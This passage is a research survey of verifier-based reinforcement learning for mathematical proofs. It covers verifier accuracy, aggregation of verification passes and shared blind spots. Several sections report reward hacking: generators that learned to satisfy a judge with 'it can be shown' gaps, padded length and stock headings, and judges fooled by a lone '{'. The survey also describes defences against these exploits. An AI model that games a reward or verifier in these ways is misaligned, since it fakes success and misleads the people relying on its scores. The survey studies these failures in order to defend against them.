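Formal proofs are an exception because Lean can check the whole argument. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes several systems that learn from this kind of checker, including DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which trains on the checker's results with GRPO-style rewards. This allows reinforcement learning without relying on a model's judgment of the proof, but only when the proof is written in code.

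DeepSeek uses the verifier's scores as the reward for proofs in prose, so it can train on any problem, including unsolved ones. But new proofs have no expert scores to correct the verifier if it is wrong.

Some methods update both generator and verifier without true labels. *Sci-CoE* (2026) starts with a small amount of labelled science data, then trains one model as both solver and verifier without any ground truth. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trains on unlabelled test problems. With the verifier frozen, its error rate rose as the generator changed, and results were worse on all five benchmarks than when both kept learning. Wu and Raghunathan could freeze their verifier more safely because the answer key still decided the reward.

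Updating the verifier keeps it suited to the generator's current work, but without outside labels it may also learn to accept the generator's mistakes. On problems with known answers, researchers can check for this by tracking false acceptances and false rejections, as *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* does. For proofs in prose, experts would need to mark a fresh sample as training continues.

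Verifier-in-the-loop training could be adapted to proofs by keeping the critiques and replacing the answer check with a verifier's score. The generator would then be revising its proofs to satisfy a model, without the answer check that guards against it merely persuading the verifier. A more cautious option is to train in the loop on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to proofs. Wu and Raghunathan tested only such problems, so it is not known whether the gain in first attempts would carry over.

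## When the generator learns to please the verifier

A generator trained on a verifier's scores writes more of whatever the verifier accepts, including flawed proofs. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores rise but the proofs don't improve to match. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of proofs can miss this danger because the generator's proofs change during training.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems. Ten are sound, 970 contain errors that the verifier always rejects, and 20 skip the hardest step by writing "it can be shown". The verifier doesn't distinguish those 20 from sound proofs and accepts 90% of each group. It rejects 98% of all flawed proofs, which would be an excellent test result. But it accepts 18 flawed proofs and only 9 sound ones, so two-thirds of the rewarded proofs skip the hardest step. The table shows what happens if training makes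 sound proofs and step-skipping proofs more common at the same rate.

| Stage of training | Sound | Skip the hard step | Other flawed proofs | Accepted | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 970 | 27 | 98% |
| Middle | 100 | 200 | 700 | 270 | 80% |
| End | 300 | 600 | 100 | 810 | 23% |

The verifier doesn't change, but its TNR falls because most flawed proofs are now of the one kind it can't detect. The generator has improved from 1% sound proofs to 30%, but the verifier accepts 81% of its proofs. In practice, the share of sound proofs would probably grow more slowly than this, because a generator can write "it can be shown" in any proof but has to find each missing argument separately.

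### Which flaw spreads first

In this example, the flaw spreads because the generator already produces it and the verifier accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which flaw a generator would exploit from how often it already produced each flaw and how often the verifier accepted it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward came from a judge model that compared its answers with the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

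For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f,$$

where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* the share of responses that show the pattern, and *f* the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards. One that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.2% earns about one reward every two steps. In the 12 main runs where the generator exploited the judge, it always started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

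All 12 of these runs used hard problems. GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one response in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5, compared with 0.54 for each rewarded response if six of the eight earn one. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted solution is often the only rewarded response in its group, so it has a large effect on training.

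Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the generator's earlier training data, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Their results therefore help predict which flaw will spread, but not how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary training.

A verifier can also become easier to exploit as its test results improve. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to compare answers with a reference. On a fixed test, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But when they used it to help reward a generator, the verifier's rewards drifted away from GPT-4o's judgements of the same answers. The generator's best average on six benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the verifier had not been fine-tuned. Lyu and colleagues later found that the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" as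 a correct answer on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%.

In experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a verifier that judged answers without any reasoning showed no reward hacking. This counts against using generative verifiers to compare two short answers, but judging a proof needs much more reasoning.

### Fluent solutions with wrong answers

The judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) read solutions to grade-school word problems and answered "Yes" or "No" without seeing a reference answer or writing a critique. When Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator against a judge twice its size, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 unseen problems rose from 69% to 90%, while the generator's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. Training with the true answers as the reward raised accuracy by about five points, so the generator could have learned more from a better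 reward.

A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not solve it. During training, the share of wrong solutions that the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 36% to 78%, while the share that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 22% to 54%.

Wang includes a solution that the larger judge accepted. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The solution correctly gives Peter 8 and Quincy 28, then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A verifier that wrote out the sum would probably catch this error, so a judge that writes critiques might do better. But the example shows that reward hacking can exploit ordinary mistakes that the judge tends to miss, without any strange text.

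### MiniMax's account of M2

MiniMax gives the most detailed account of reward hacking in proof training, which it saw while training M2, the model generation before M3. A single verifier set the reward by comparing each proof with a marking scheme. The training scores looked good for several hundred steps, but the proofs were changing in other ways.

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
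|---|---|---|
| Proofs with a high training score but a low independent score | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs opening with "To prove" or "To solve" | About 80% | About 10% |
| Proofs opening with "We are given" | About 10% | About 90% |
| Proofs with headings such as "Step 1" or "Verification" | Not stated | 70–80% |

For the first row, MiniMax counted proofs that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 in training and at most 0.3 from a separate scorer. The rise in this count doesn't by itself show that the verifier had become less reliable, because when more proofs get high scores, the number of wrong ones among them also grows, even if their proportion stays the same.

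The generator also began to replace hard steps with phrases such as "it can be shown" or "after simplification". MiniMax explains that the verifier rarely caught these gaps because the surrounding text was correct and contained the terms in the marking scheme. Longer proofs also helped, since they covered more of those terms and made gaps harder to detect. The generator learned which wording and format the single judge rewarded, and which errors it tended not to penalize.

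MiniMax then had an independent judge mark 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 that had received perfect training scores. The judge rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. The proofs' average score was 0.55, compared with 0.99 in training.

One problem was about covering a floor with tiles of a shape shown in a figure, but the figure was missing. The generator assumed the tile was a two-by-two square and dismissed some of the other shapes as "checked via dual-colorings and system analysis", without giving the analysis. It received full marks. No one could properly solve this problem without the figure, so keeping it in the training data could only reward guesses.

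In another problem, a whole number is unlucky if it can't be written as (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1) with whole numbers *x* and *y* above 1. The generator wrote that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky and that simplifying the equation "leads to contradictions", but it didn't derive any. This proof also got full marks, although the claim is false, because 225 is 15² and also equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

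The independent judge rightly gave the second proof a low score, but for a false reason. It claimed that 9 equals (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), which is 8. In another of the four cases that MiniMax prints, the judge rejected a correct final answer, "yes", by falsely claiming that 32 and −1 leave the same remainder when divided by 2,011. That proof had serious gaps, so it didn't deserve full marks either. But these mistakes make the 17% figure only a rough estimate.

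The developer reported all of this itself, and the accompanying *MaxProof* paper comes largely from the same company. The paper adds the sample of 30 proofs and the printed cases, but no human grades for the sample. The style changes are easier to trust than the correctness figures, because a program can count headings and openings without judging the mathematics.

Training with a single judge doesn't always lead to exploitation. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, using marks from one small judge with a detailed marking scheme. The model's scores on two separate proof benchmarks rose along with its training reward. Qu and colleagues had removed problems on which no attempt succeeded. This may have helped, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, but the MiniMax and *QED-Nano* runs differ in too many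 other ways to identify why their results differed.

### The defences built for M3

For M3, MiniMax replaced the single judge with a longer procedure. A program first gives a score of 0 to empty proofs, repeated boilerplate, unfinished reasoning and proofs over a length limit. This takes little compute and saves calls to the judges. It also helps because models can give credit to text that is obviously not a proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judges that gave credit to responses where an error message had replaced the proof, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. But fixed rules catch only failures the developer foresaw, and a length limit can reject a correct proof.

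A separate model then rewrites each remaining proof into a common format, removing standard openings, step headings and "Verification" sections, so the generator can no longer earn marks with them. But this needs another model call for every proof, and the rewriting model could introduce an error or fill a gap that the generator left. MiniMax saw a related problem when M3 judged proofs during its later search for solutions. A verifier can fill in the missing steps of an unfinished proof and then approve the completed version. MiniMax reports that some of the largest gains came from instructing the verifier to separate what the proof contains from what it has inferred itself.

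Three judges then score the rewritten proof. Two use a marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without one. Marking schemes keep the scores consistent, but a generator can learn to satisfy them only superficially. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), which wasn't specifically about mathematics, a generator learned to claim that it had met the criteria while leaving out the derivation. Regrading with instructions not to reward such claims lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.42.

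A proof can't gain points by matching the terms of a marking scheme if the judge doesn't have one, but such a judge may score well-written proofs too highly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a 0–7 scale. One of them received 7 without this material and 1 with it. Using judges with and without marking schemes makes it harder for a proof to pass by exploiting a weakness in one of them, but it slows scoring to between several seconds and tens of seconds per proof. Qu and colleagues chose a smaller judge partly to avoid such delays.

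The final reward is the lowest of the three scores, which makes false acceptances rarer but lets one mistaken objection reject a correct proof.

MiniMax also skips any group of proofs whose scores are almost the same. Like GRPO, its training method divides the difference between each proof's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If seven proofs score 5.0 and one scores 5.1, the method reinforces the higher-scoring proof as strongly as a perfect proof among seven worthless ones. A difference of 0.1 is probably noise, so skipping the group avoids training on it, but the generator then learns nothing from those attempts.

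### Why accuracy is the wrong target

MiniMax designed this procedure to minimise false acceptances, even at the expense of accuracy. Suppose two verifiers each judge 100 sound proofs and 900 flawed ones:

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Accuracy | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 | 45 | 95.0% | 32% |
| Strict | 50 | 9 | 94.1% | 15% |

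The lenient verifier is slightly more accurate, but about a third of the proofs it rewards are flawed. The strict verifier rejects half of the sound proofs, which slows learning, but the generator can still learn from the other half. A false acceptance does lasting damage if the generator can repeat the flaw on other problems.

If the verifier consistently rejects a certain kind of correct proof, the generator will learn to avoid it. MiniMax's view that a false rejection usually loses just one candidate proof is too optimistic in that case. An expert review of M3's solutions to olympiad problems suggests that the generator did learn something like this. On three fairly routine problems, the solutions earned full marks but relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the main idea. MiniMax attributes this defensive style to the strict reward.

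The same review confirmed that every selected solution with a score of 7 out of 7 was complete and correct. This is encouraging, but these solutions had also been through many rounds of revision and selection, so the result doesn't show how reliable the training reward was. MiniMax does not report a false-acceptance curve for M3 to compare with M2's, or runs that leave out one defence at a time, so it is unclear which defences are worth keeping.

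### Warning signs during training

After M2, MiniMax built a dashboard that tracks several signs of reward hacking:

- a growing gap between training scores and scores on a separate evaluation
- scores that bunch at two extremes
- longer proofs or longer hidden reasoning
- different score trends on proof problems and other problems
- more proofs with the same headings or opening words
- more phrases that stand in for a missing argument
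- changes in how often the model writes "Wait" to correct itself in its hidden reasoning

It also combines signs like these into an overall score. MiniMax recommends watching for disagreement between verifiers as well.

Most of these signs are easy to measure, but they can be misleading. The proofs in *QED-Nano* also grew longer during training, while benchmark scores improved. In Wang's experiments, one judge accepted nearly all wrong solutions by the end of training. Tracking length would not have revealed this, because the wrong solutions it accepted were about as long as the other solutions, at 186 tokens against 183.

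The most direct check is still to mark a fresh sample of high-scoring proofs at regular intervals. A verifier that isn't used to compute the reward can do this more cheaply than an expert, but it can also make mistakes, as MiniMax's independent judge did.

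## Combining many verification passes

A developer can combine several verdicts on a proof into one decision by taking the lowest score, as MiniMax does with three scores, by averaging the scores, as GenRM does with its probabilities of "Yes", or by following the majority. The three methods give very different results when a single pass usually misses the flaw.

### One objection or a majority

Suppose a verifier runs eight independent passes, each with a 30% chance of catching the flaw in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct one. If one objection is enough to reject a proof, the verifier catches 94% of flawed proofs, because the chance that all eight passes miss the flaw is $0.7^8$, or 5.8%. But it also rejects 34% of correct proofs, because the chance that all eight passes accept a correct proof is only $0.95^8$, or 66%.

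| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 70% | 5% |
| Eight passes, reject if most object | 94% | Almost none |
| Eight passes, reject after two objections | 26% | 6% |
| Eight passes, reject after one objection | 6% | 34% |

A majority vote over eight passes catches fewer flaws here than a single pass, because most of the passes usually miss the flaw. Adding passes makes this worse, since the share of passes that object to the solution settles near 30%. A majority vote helps only with flaws that a single pass catches more than half the time.

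Over many passes, about 95% accept a correct proof and 70% accept a flawed one, so a developer can average the verdicts and set the acceptance threshold between those figures. With eight passes and a threshold of 80%, a proof is rejected if two or more passes object. The average can also be used to rank proofs, since a proof with one objection scores higher than one with seven.

### Flaws that no pass catches

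Now suppose that the model never detects 20% of flaws, however many passes it makes, and detects each of the others in 30% of passes. Eight passes then miss 20% plus 5.8% of the remaining 80%, or about 25% of all flaws. More passes bring the miss rate closer to 20% but never below it. The table uses the one-objection rule, and its last column assumes that one proof in ten is correct.

| Passes | Flaws missed, all visible | Flaws missed, 20% invisible | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed share of accepted proofs, 20% invisible |
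|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% | 5% | 88% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 25% | 34% | 77% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 20% | 56% | 81% |
| 64 | Almost none | 20% | 96% | 98% |

After eight passes, about four-fifths of the flawed proofs that remain have flaws that are invisible to the verifier. Further passes reject few of these proofs but many correct ones, so a proof accepted after 64 passes is less likely to be correct than one accepted after eight.

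Verification passes are not independent in practice, since they often come from one model reading the same text. Different models also share mistakes, so nine frontier judges can provide only about as much information as two independent votes. In the extreme case, a verifier can't detect a flaw however many passes it makes. The false proof that passed all 24 of the Nemotron system's judgements may have had such a flaw.

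However, the one-objection rule rejects fewer correct proofs when the passes are dependent. If the verifier objects to the same 5% of correct proofs on every pass and to no others, eight passes reject only 5% of them. The 96% in the table is therefore a worst case that assumes every correct proof is equally likely to receive a false objection.

### Reading a proof in smaller pieces

Huang and colleagues tested three versions of the one-objection rule, which they call pessimistic verification:

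- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version divides the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check on each, with instructions to look closely at that chunk.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a check finds an error.

With three levels, the progressive version makes at most seven checks. An obvious error takes only one check to catch, and proofs that pass the earlier checks are read more closely.

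In a preliminary experiment on 300 graded olympiad proofs, majority voting hardly improved as the number of passes grew, while the simple pessimistic version improved steadily. The progressive version gave the best results for the compute it used on all three test sets that Huang and colleagues used. Extra tokens also helped more in the progressive version than in a single, longer pass.

The reported results for GPT-5-mini cover the full set of 1,000 olympiad proofs. The true negative rate for a single pass is not published, but it can be calculated from the true positive rate and the harmonic mean of the two rates.

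| Method | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 91.7% | About 66% |
| Progressive, up to seven passes | 85.0% | 81.6% |

If seven passes made errors independently at the single-pass rates, together they would accept fewer than 0.1% of flawed proofs and reject 45% of correct ones. The progressive version accepted 18% of flawed proofs and rejected 15% of correct ones, so both kinds of mistake must be concentrated in particular proofs. The comparison is rough because the later passes focus on parts of the proof and short proofs get fewer passes.

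Some of the accepted proofs had only small slips, because Huang and colleagues counted any proof with fewer than 7 points out of 7 as flawed. The 15% rejection rate for full-mark proofs is also higher than the rate of invented errors. In 20 of GPT-5-mini's rejections of full-mark proofs, they found ten critical errors that the graders had missed, six minor errors and four nonsensical objections. If that sample is typical, only about 3% of full-mark proofs were rejected because of nonsensical objections.

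They also used the method in a refinement loop with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six problems of IMO 2025, and marked the final proofs by hand. The model scored 13 points out of 42 with single attempts and no verification, 17 with 12 simple passes per proof, and 22 with the progressive version, which allowed up to 15 passes. The progressive version used about 985,000 tokens, weighted by price, compared with 1.31 million for the simple version and 129,000 for the single attempts.

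The whole gain came from the first problem, where the score rose from 2 to 6, and the third, where it rose from 0 to 7. The score on the fifth fell by two points. Because the test was a single run on six problems, the five-point lead over the simple version could easily be luck. A second test ran each method three times on 12 harder problems with known answers. The progressive version again reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, although the loop sometimes introduced errors into a correct solution.

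### DeepSeekMath-V2's search

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues use both an average and a unanimous vote. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in all. Each round then works as follows:

1. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
2. It pairs each proof with eight of its critiques, chosen at random but with priority for those that report an error.
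3. The model writes one revised proof for each pair, which adds up to 512 new proofs.

The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If each new proof also gets 64 critiques, a single round needs 32,768 of them.

Averaging the scores is a sensible way to choose proofs for revision. In 64 passes, most flawed proofs will receive at least one objection, so ranking by the lowest score would tie nearly all of them at the bottom. Ranking by the average can still place a proof with two objections above one with forty.

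The unanimous vote is a strict test, but a flawed proof can still pass because the search tests so many. If only 5% of critiques would find a subtle flaw, it gets past 64 independent critiques about 4% of the time. If all 512 proofs in a round had flaws like this, about 19 would pass, and the search stops once one does. A correct proof also has only about a 4% chance of passing if each critique has a 5% chance of raising a false objection. For an even chance of passing, that rate has to be about 1%.

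Mathematical experts, whom Shao and colleagues do not name, assessed the highest-scoring proofs from three contests.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The results are strong evidence that the whole system can write correct proofs of hard contest problems. They are weaker evidence that the verifier is reliable, because a strong generator's proofs are mostly correct, so even a poor verifier would usually be right when it accepted one.

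All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues don't report whether a flawed proof of any of the other four problems also passed all 64. Even if none did, 20 proofs are a small sample. If 14% of proofs that pass all 64 checks were flawed, 20 in a row would still be correct about one time in twenty. The results also don't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

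### MaxProof's search

MaxProof, MiniMax's search method, uses far fewer checks. The M3 model writes, checks and revises the proofs, then chooses the final one.

| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | MaxProof |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs at the start | 64 | 32 |
| Checks of each proof | 64 | 4 |
| New proofs per round | 512 | 8 |
| Score used for ranking | Average | Lowest |
| Stops early when | One proof passes every check | Two proofs get full marks on every check |
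| Maximum rounds | 16 | 10 |

At these settings, MaxProof writes at most 112 proofs and makes at most 448 checks, compared with 4,096 critiques in DeepSeek's search before any revision.

In each round, M3 revises the four best proofs that don't already have full marks, skipping near-duplicates. It writes two revisions of each. One repairs the errors in the critique and keeps the rest, so that M3 doesn't discard a nearly correct proof. The other tries a different route, so that M3 doesn't keep repairing a proof that can't be fixed. Both revisions use short summaries of the other attempts, which let M3 reuse an idea or avoid an approach that failed.

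The search continues after finding one full-mark proof because four checks can easily miss a flaw. A flaw that each check catches 30% of the time gets past all four with probability 24%. Two proofs with such flaws both pass with probability 5.8%, if their flaws are unrelated. But M3 wrote both proofs and may have revised both from the same parent, so they can share a flaw that it cannot detect.

M3 chooses the final proof by comparing the four best in pairs, with three votes per comparison. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that combining proof judging with direct comparison worked best when they scaled both methods to millions of tokens.

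MiniMax reports these contest scores, out of 42:

| | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M3, one attempt | 27 | 26 |
| M3 with MaxProof | 35 | 36 |

MiniMax says both scores with MaxProof were above the human gold-medal threshold, but for the IMO, 35 was exactly the threshold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. MiniMax does not say who marked the proofs when it presents the totals. It reports that experts who reviewed M3's solutions agreed with the scores, including full marks on nine problems, but does not name them.

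It is also unclear whether M3 had reference solutions when it checked the contest proofs. MiniMax's published verifier prompt has a place for one, but the published algorithm gives the verifier only the problem and the proof. If M3 did have them, we could infer little from the results about searching for proofs of unsolved problems.

On the USAMO, most or all of the gain over a single attempt seems to come from picking out good first attempts. According to MiniMax's record of the best score in the pool after each round, the best of the first 32 proofs of each problem already added up to 36 points, the same as the final score. In that record, revision raised the best score only on the second problem, from 2 points to 6, and the final comparison then chose a 2-point proof because M3 preferred its style. MiniMax nevertheless argues that sampling 32 proofs alone would have raised the scores by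 much less than the full procedure did. In its notes on the sixth problem, it also attributes the full marks to revision, which contradicts the record.

Revision mattered more on the IMO, where the best first attempts totaled 24 points and the final proofs 35. On the first problem, the best score rose from 1 to 7 when M3 filled in an induction step it had glossed over. The fourth reached full marks only near the end of the search, after M3 tried a different argument. But a single attempt per problem scored 27, more than the 24 for the best first attempts, so the two figures must come from different runs or different marking. The eight-point gain from 27 to 35 is therefore only a rough measure of what the search added.

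### More checks or more solutions?

Each check uses compute that could have paid for part of another solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses on problems with final answers. One method was answer voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. The other sampled fewer solutions and chose among them with a GenRM-style verifier. They measured the compute for *S* solutions with *V* critiques each as

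$$C = S(1+\lambda V),$$

where λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. With their fine-tuned verifiers, λ was 2, so writing eight solutions and judging each 32 times costs as much as writing 520 solutions for a vote.

With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 competition problems, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute used to generate critiques, they found that the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. More votes don't help when a wrong answer is the most common one, but a verifier can still pick out a rare correct solution. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the verifier scored almost twice as high as voting but used 256 times as much compute.

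Voting also did better at small budgets with QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length. On AIME 2025, verification took four times the compute to match voting, and 16 times to gain 2.5%. These are all older models, and better verification requires less compute. On the competition problems, a fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less than the same model with only a prompt.

Singhi and colleagues estimated how developers who use a verifier should divide a growing compute budget $C$ between solutions and critiques. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With 16 times the compute, a developer would therefore generate about five times as many solutions and about three times as many critiques of each.

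Answer voting doesn't work for proofs. When a problem asks for a number, agreement is useful evidence because correct solutions reach the same number and wrong ones often differ. But every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same statement, so a vote on conclusions would be unanimous even if every proof were wrong. Comparing the arguments doesn't help either, because two correct proofs can have nothing in common.

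Proofs therefore need verification even on a small budget, and a developer must decide how many proofs to divide the checks among. Suppose the developer has the budget to generate 72 texts, each a proof or a critique. One proof in ten is correct, the passes have the same rates as before, and 20% of flaws are invisible to every pass. The developer picks at random among the proofs that pass every check.

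| Use of the budget | At least one proof is correct | The chosen proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 24 proofs, 2 checks each | 92% | 14% |
| 8 proofs, 8 checks each | 57% | 22% |
| 4 proofs, 17 checks each | 34% | 12% |

With only two checks per proof, at least one of the 24 proofs is probably correct, but too many flawed ones also pass. With 17 checks per proof, so few proofs can be generated that usually none is correct. The best split between generating and checking depends on the rates, which is another reason to measure them on the generator's own proofs.

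Extra checks are wasted when the generator has no workable idea. On the sixth problem of IMO 2025, MaxProof's best score was 0 at the start and still 0 after ten rounds. Only a different approach or a stronger generator could have helped.

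## Whether a verifier shares the generator's blind spots

A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the generator makes and the verifier systematically misses. Extra verification passes don't help if the verifier misses the error every time. The harm depends on how often the generator makes such errors. The risk seems greatest when one model does both jobs, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, whose generator and verifier end up with the same weights.

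### Slips, false beliefs and familiar reasoning

Suppose a proof contains a random slip, such as 7 × 8 = 54. A verifier that overlooks it on one pass will probably catch it on another.

A proof might claim that every continuous function on an open interval is bounded. This is false, because 1/*x* is continuous between 0 and 1 but grows without limit near 0. A model that treats this claim as true can write it as a generator and accept it as a verifier, however many times it checks the proof.

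A verifier may also be able to detect an error but be more lenient toward reasoning that resembles its own. For example, it might accept "the other case is similar" in a proof structured like one it would write, but check the same case carefully in a proof with an unfamiliar structure.

These causes call for different cures:

| Cause of the miss | Written critique | Fresh context | Different model |
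|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually helps, by redoing the step | Usually helps | Usually helps |
| False belief | Helps only if the reasoning runs into a contradiction | Doesn't help | Helps if the other model doesn't share the belief |
| Preference for similar reasoning | May help, if the critique works out the step independently | Helps a little, because the proof still reads the same | Helps if the other model reasons differently |

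A verifier with a fresh context sees the finished proof without the generator's earlier working. The fresh context stops the model from simply continuing its own argument, but doesn't change what the model learned in training.

*Discover and Prove* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems in Lean, has some evidence for this division. On number theory and algebra problems, self-verification cut minor computational errors from nine to four. On combinatorics problems, the model often misread the question or invented conditions that weren't in it, and self-verification did little to reduce these errors. The counts are very small, but they fit the idea that self-verification mainly removes slips.

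### How much a verifier adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as both generators and verifiers. The nine sets of problems included grade-school mathematics, AIME, Sudoku and factual questions, all with answers that a program could check. They compared pairs of models by verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. This is how much accuracy improves from keeping only the solutions the verifier accepts.

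With generator accuracy *p*, true positive rate *t* and false acceptance rate *f*, the gain is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose the generator is right half the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or 0.69, a gain of 0.19 over the generator's 0.50. If the verifier accepts only 20% of wrong solutions, precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and the gain is 0.32. Halving false acceptances raises the verifier's accuracy only from 75% to 85%, but increases the gain by about two-thirds.

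Lu and colleagues intend the gain to predict the result of rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. They checked this on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem. The gain predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

The prediction can still be too high for a particular pair. If the generator always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, the formula gives a gain of 0.19 with the first set of rates, but resampling achieves nothing. On the problems the generator fails, every new sample is also wrong, and the verifier eventually accepts one. The gain is a better guide when a user can leave a problem unanswered.

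### Judging one's own family

Lu and colleagues found that verification brought the smallest gains when a model checked its own solutions. Gains were slightly larger when it checked solutions from another model in its family, such as when a large Qwen3 model checked a small one's, and largest when it checked solutions from a different family. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own results. They were also more likely than weaker models to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

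To test whether resemblance matters, they embedded the solutions of 12 models and measured how similar each pair of models was. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain fell significantly as similarity rose. Higher similarity on a second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the generator's text, was also associated with more false acceptances.

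Lu and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions trained further to reason, including with GRPO. The further training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong solutions and reduced the gain from self-verification. Verification across model families improved with the same training.

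Every verifier was instructed to explain its analysis before giving a verdict. Writing out the reasoning therefore wasn't enough to remove the difference between how verifiers judged their own solutions and how they judged other models' solutions, whatever caused it.

The size of the gain is weak evidence of bias, though, because it depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its gain is 0.19 for a generator that is right half the time but only 0.10 for one that is right 80% of the time, since there is less left to improve. A strong model judging its own solutions is closer to the second case, and when it judges weaker models' solutions it is often closer to the first. The rise in false acceptances is better evidence because that rate doesn't depend directly on how many solutions are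 wrong, although it does depend on which errors the generator still makes.

### Do strong models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from self-verification partly because they already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

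An invented example shows how this could produce the whole pattern without any preference for familiar reasoning. A model makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 come from false beliefs. A check catches 90% of slips and none of the false beliefs. If the model doesn't check while solving, a later verification pass catches 54 of the 100 errors and accepts 46%. If it does check while solving, it fixes 54 slips and leaves 46 errors. The later pass then catches about five of these and accepts 88%. The verifier is the same in both cases, but its false acceptance rate almost doubles because the model has already fixed most of the slips.

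The same model would do much better at checking solutions from a Llama 3 model that never checked its own work, because many slips would remain. The link with similarity doesn't rule this out either, because two models that both reconsider their work probably produce similar solutions, and both have already removed their easy errors.

But the keyword count doesn't show that the explanation is right. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and can check a step without using the listed phrases. The comparison also covers only four families, and the two that check themselves most are the stronger solvers, so other differences between the families could matter. A more direct test would have a model solve the same problems with and without extended reasoning and then verify both sets of solutions. If it caught many more errors in the set without extended reasoning, that would support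 the explanation.

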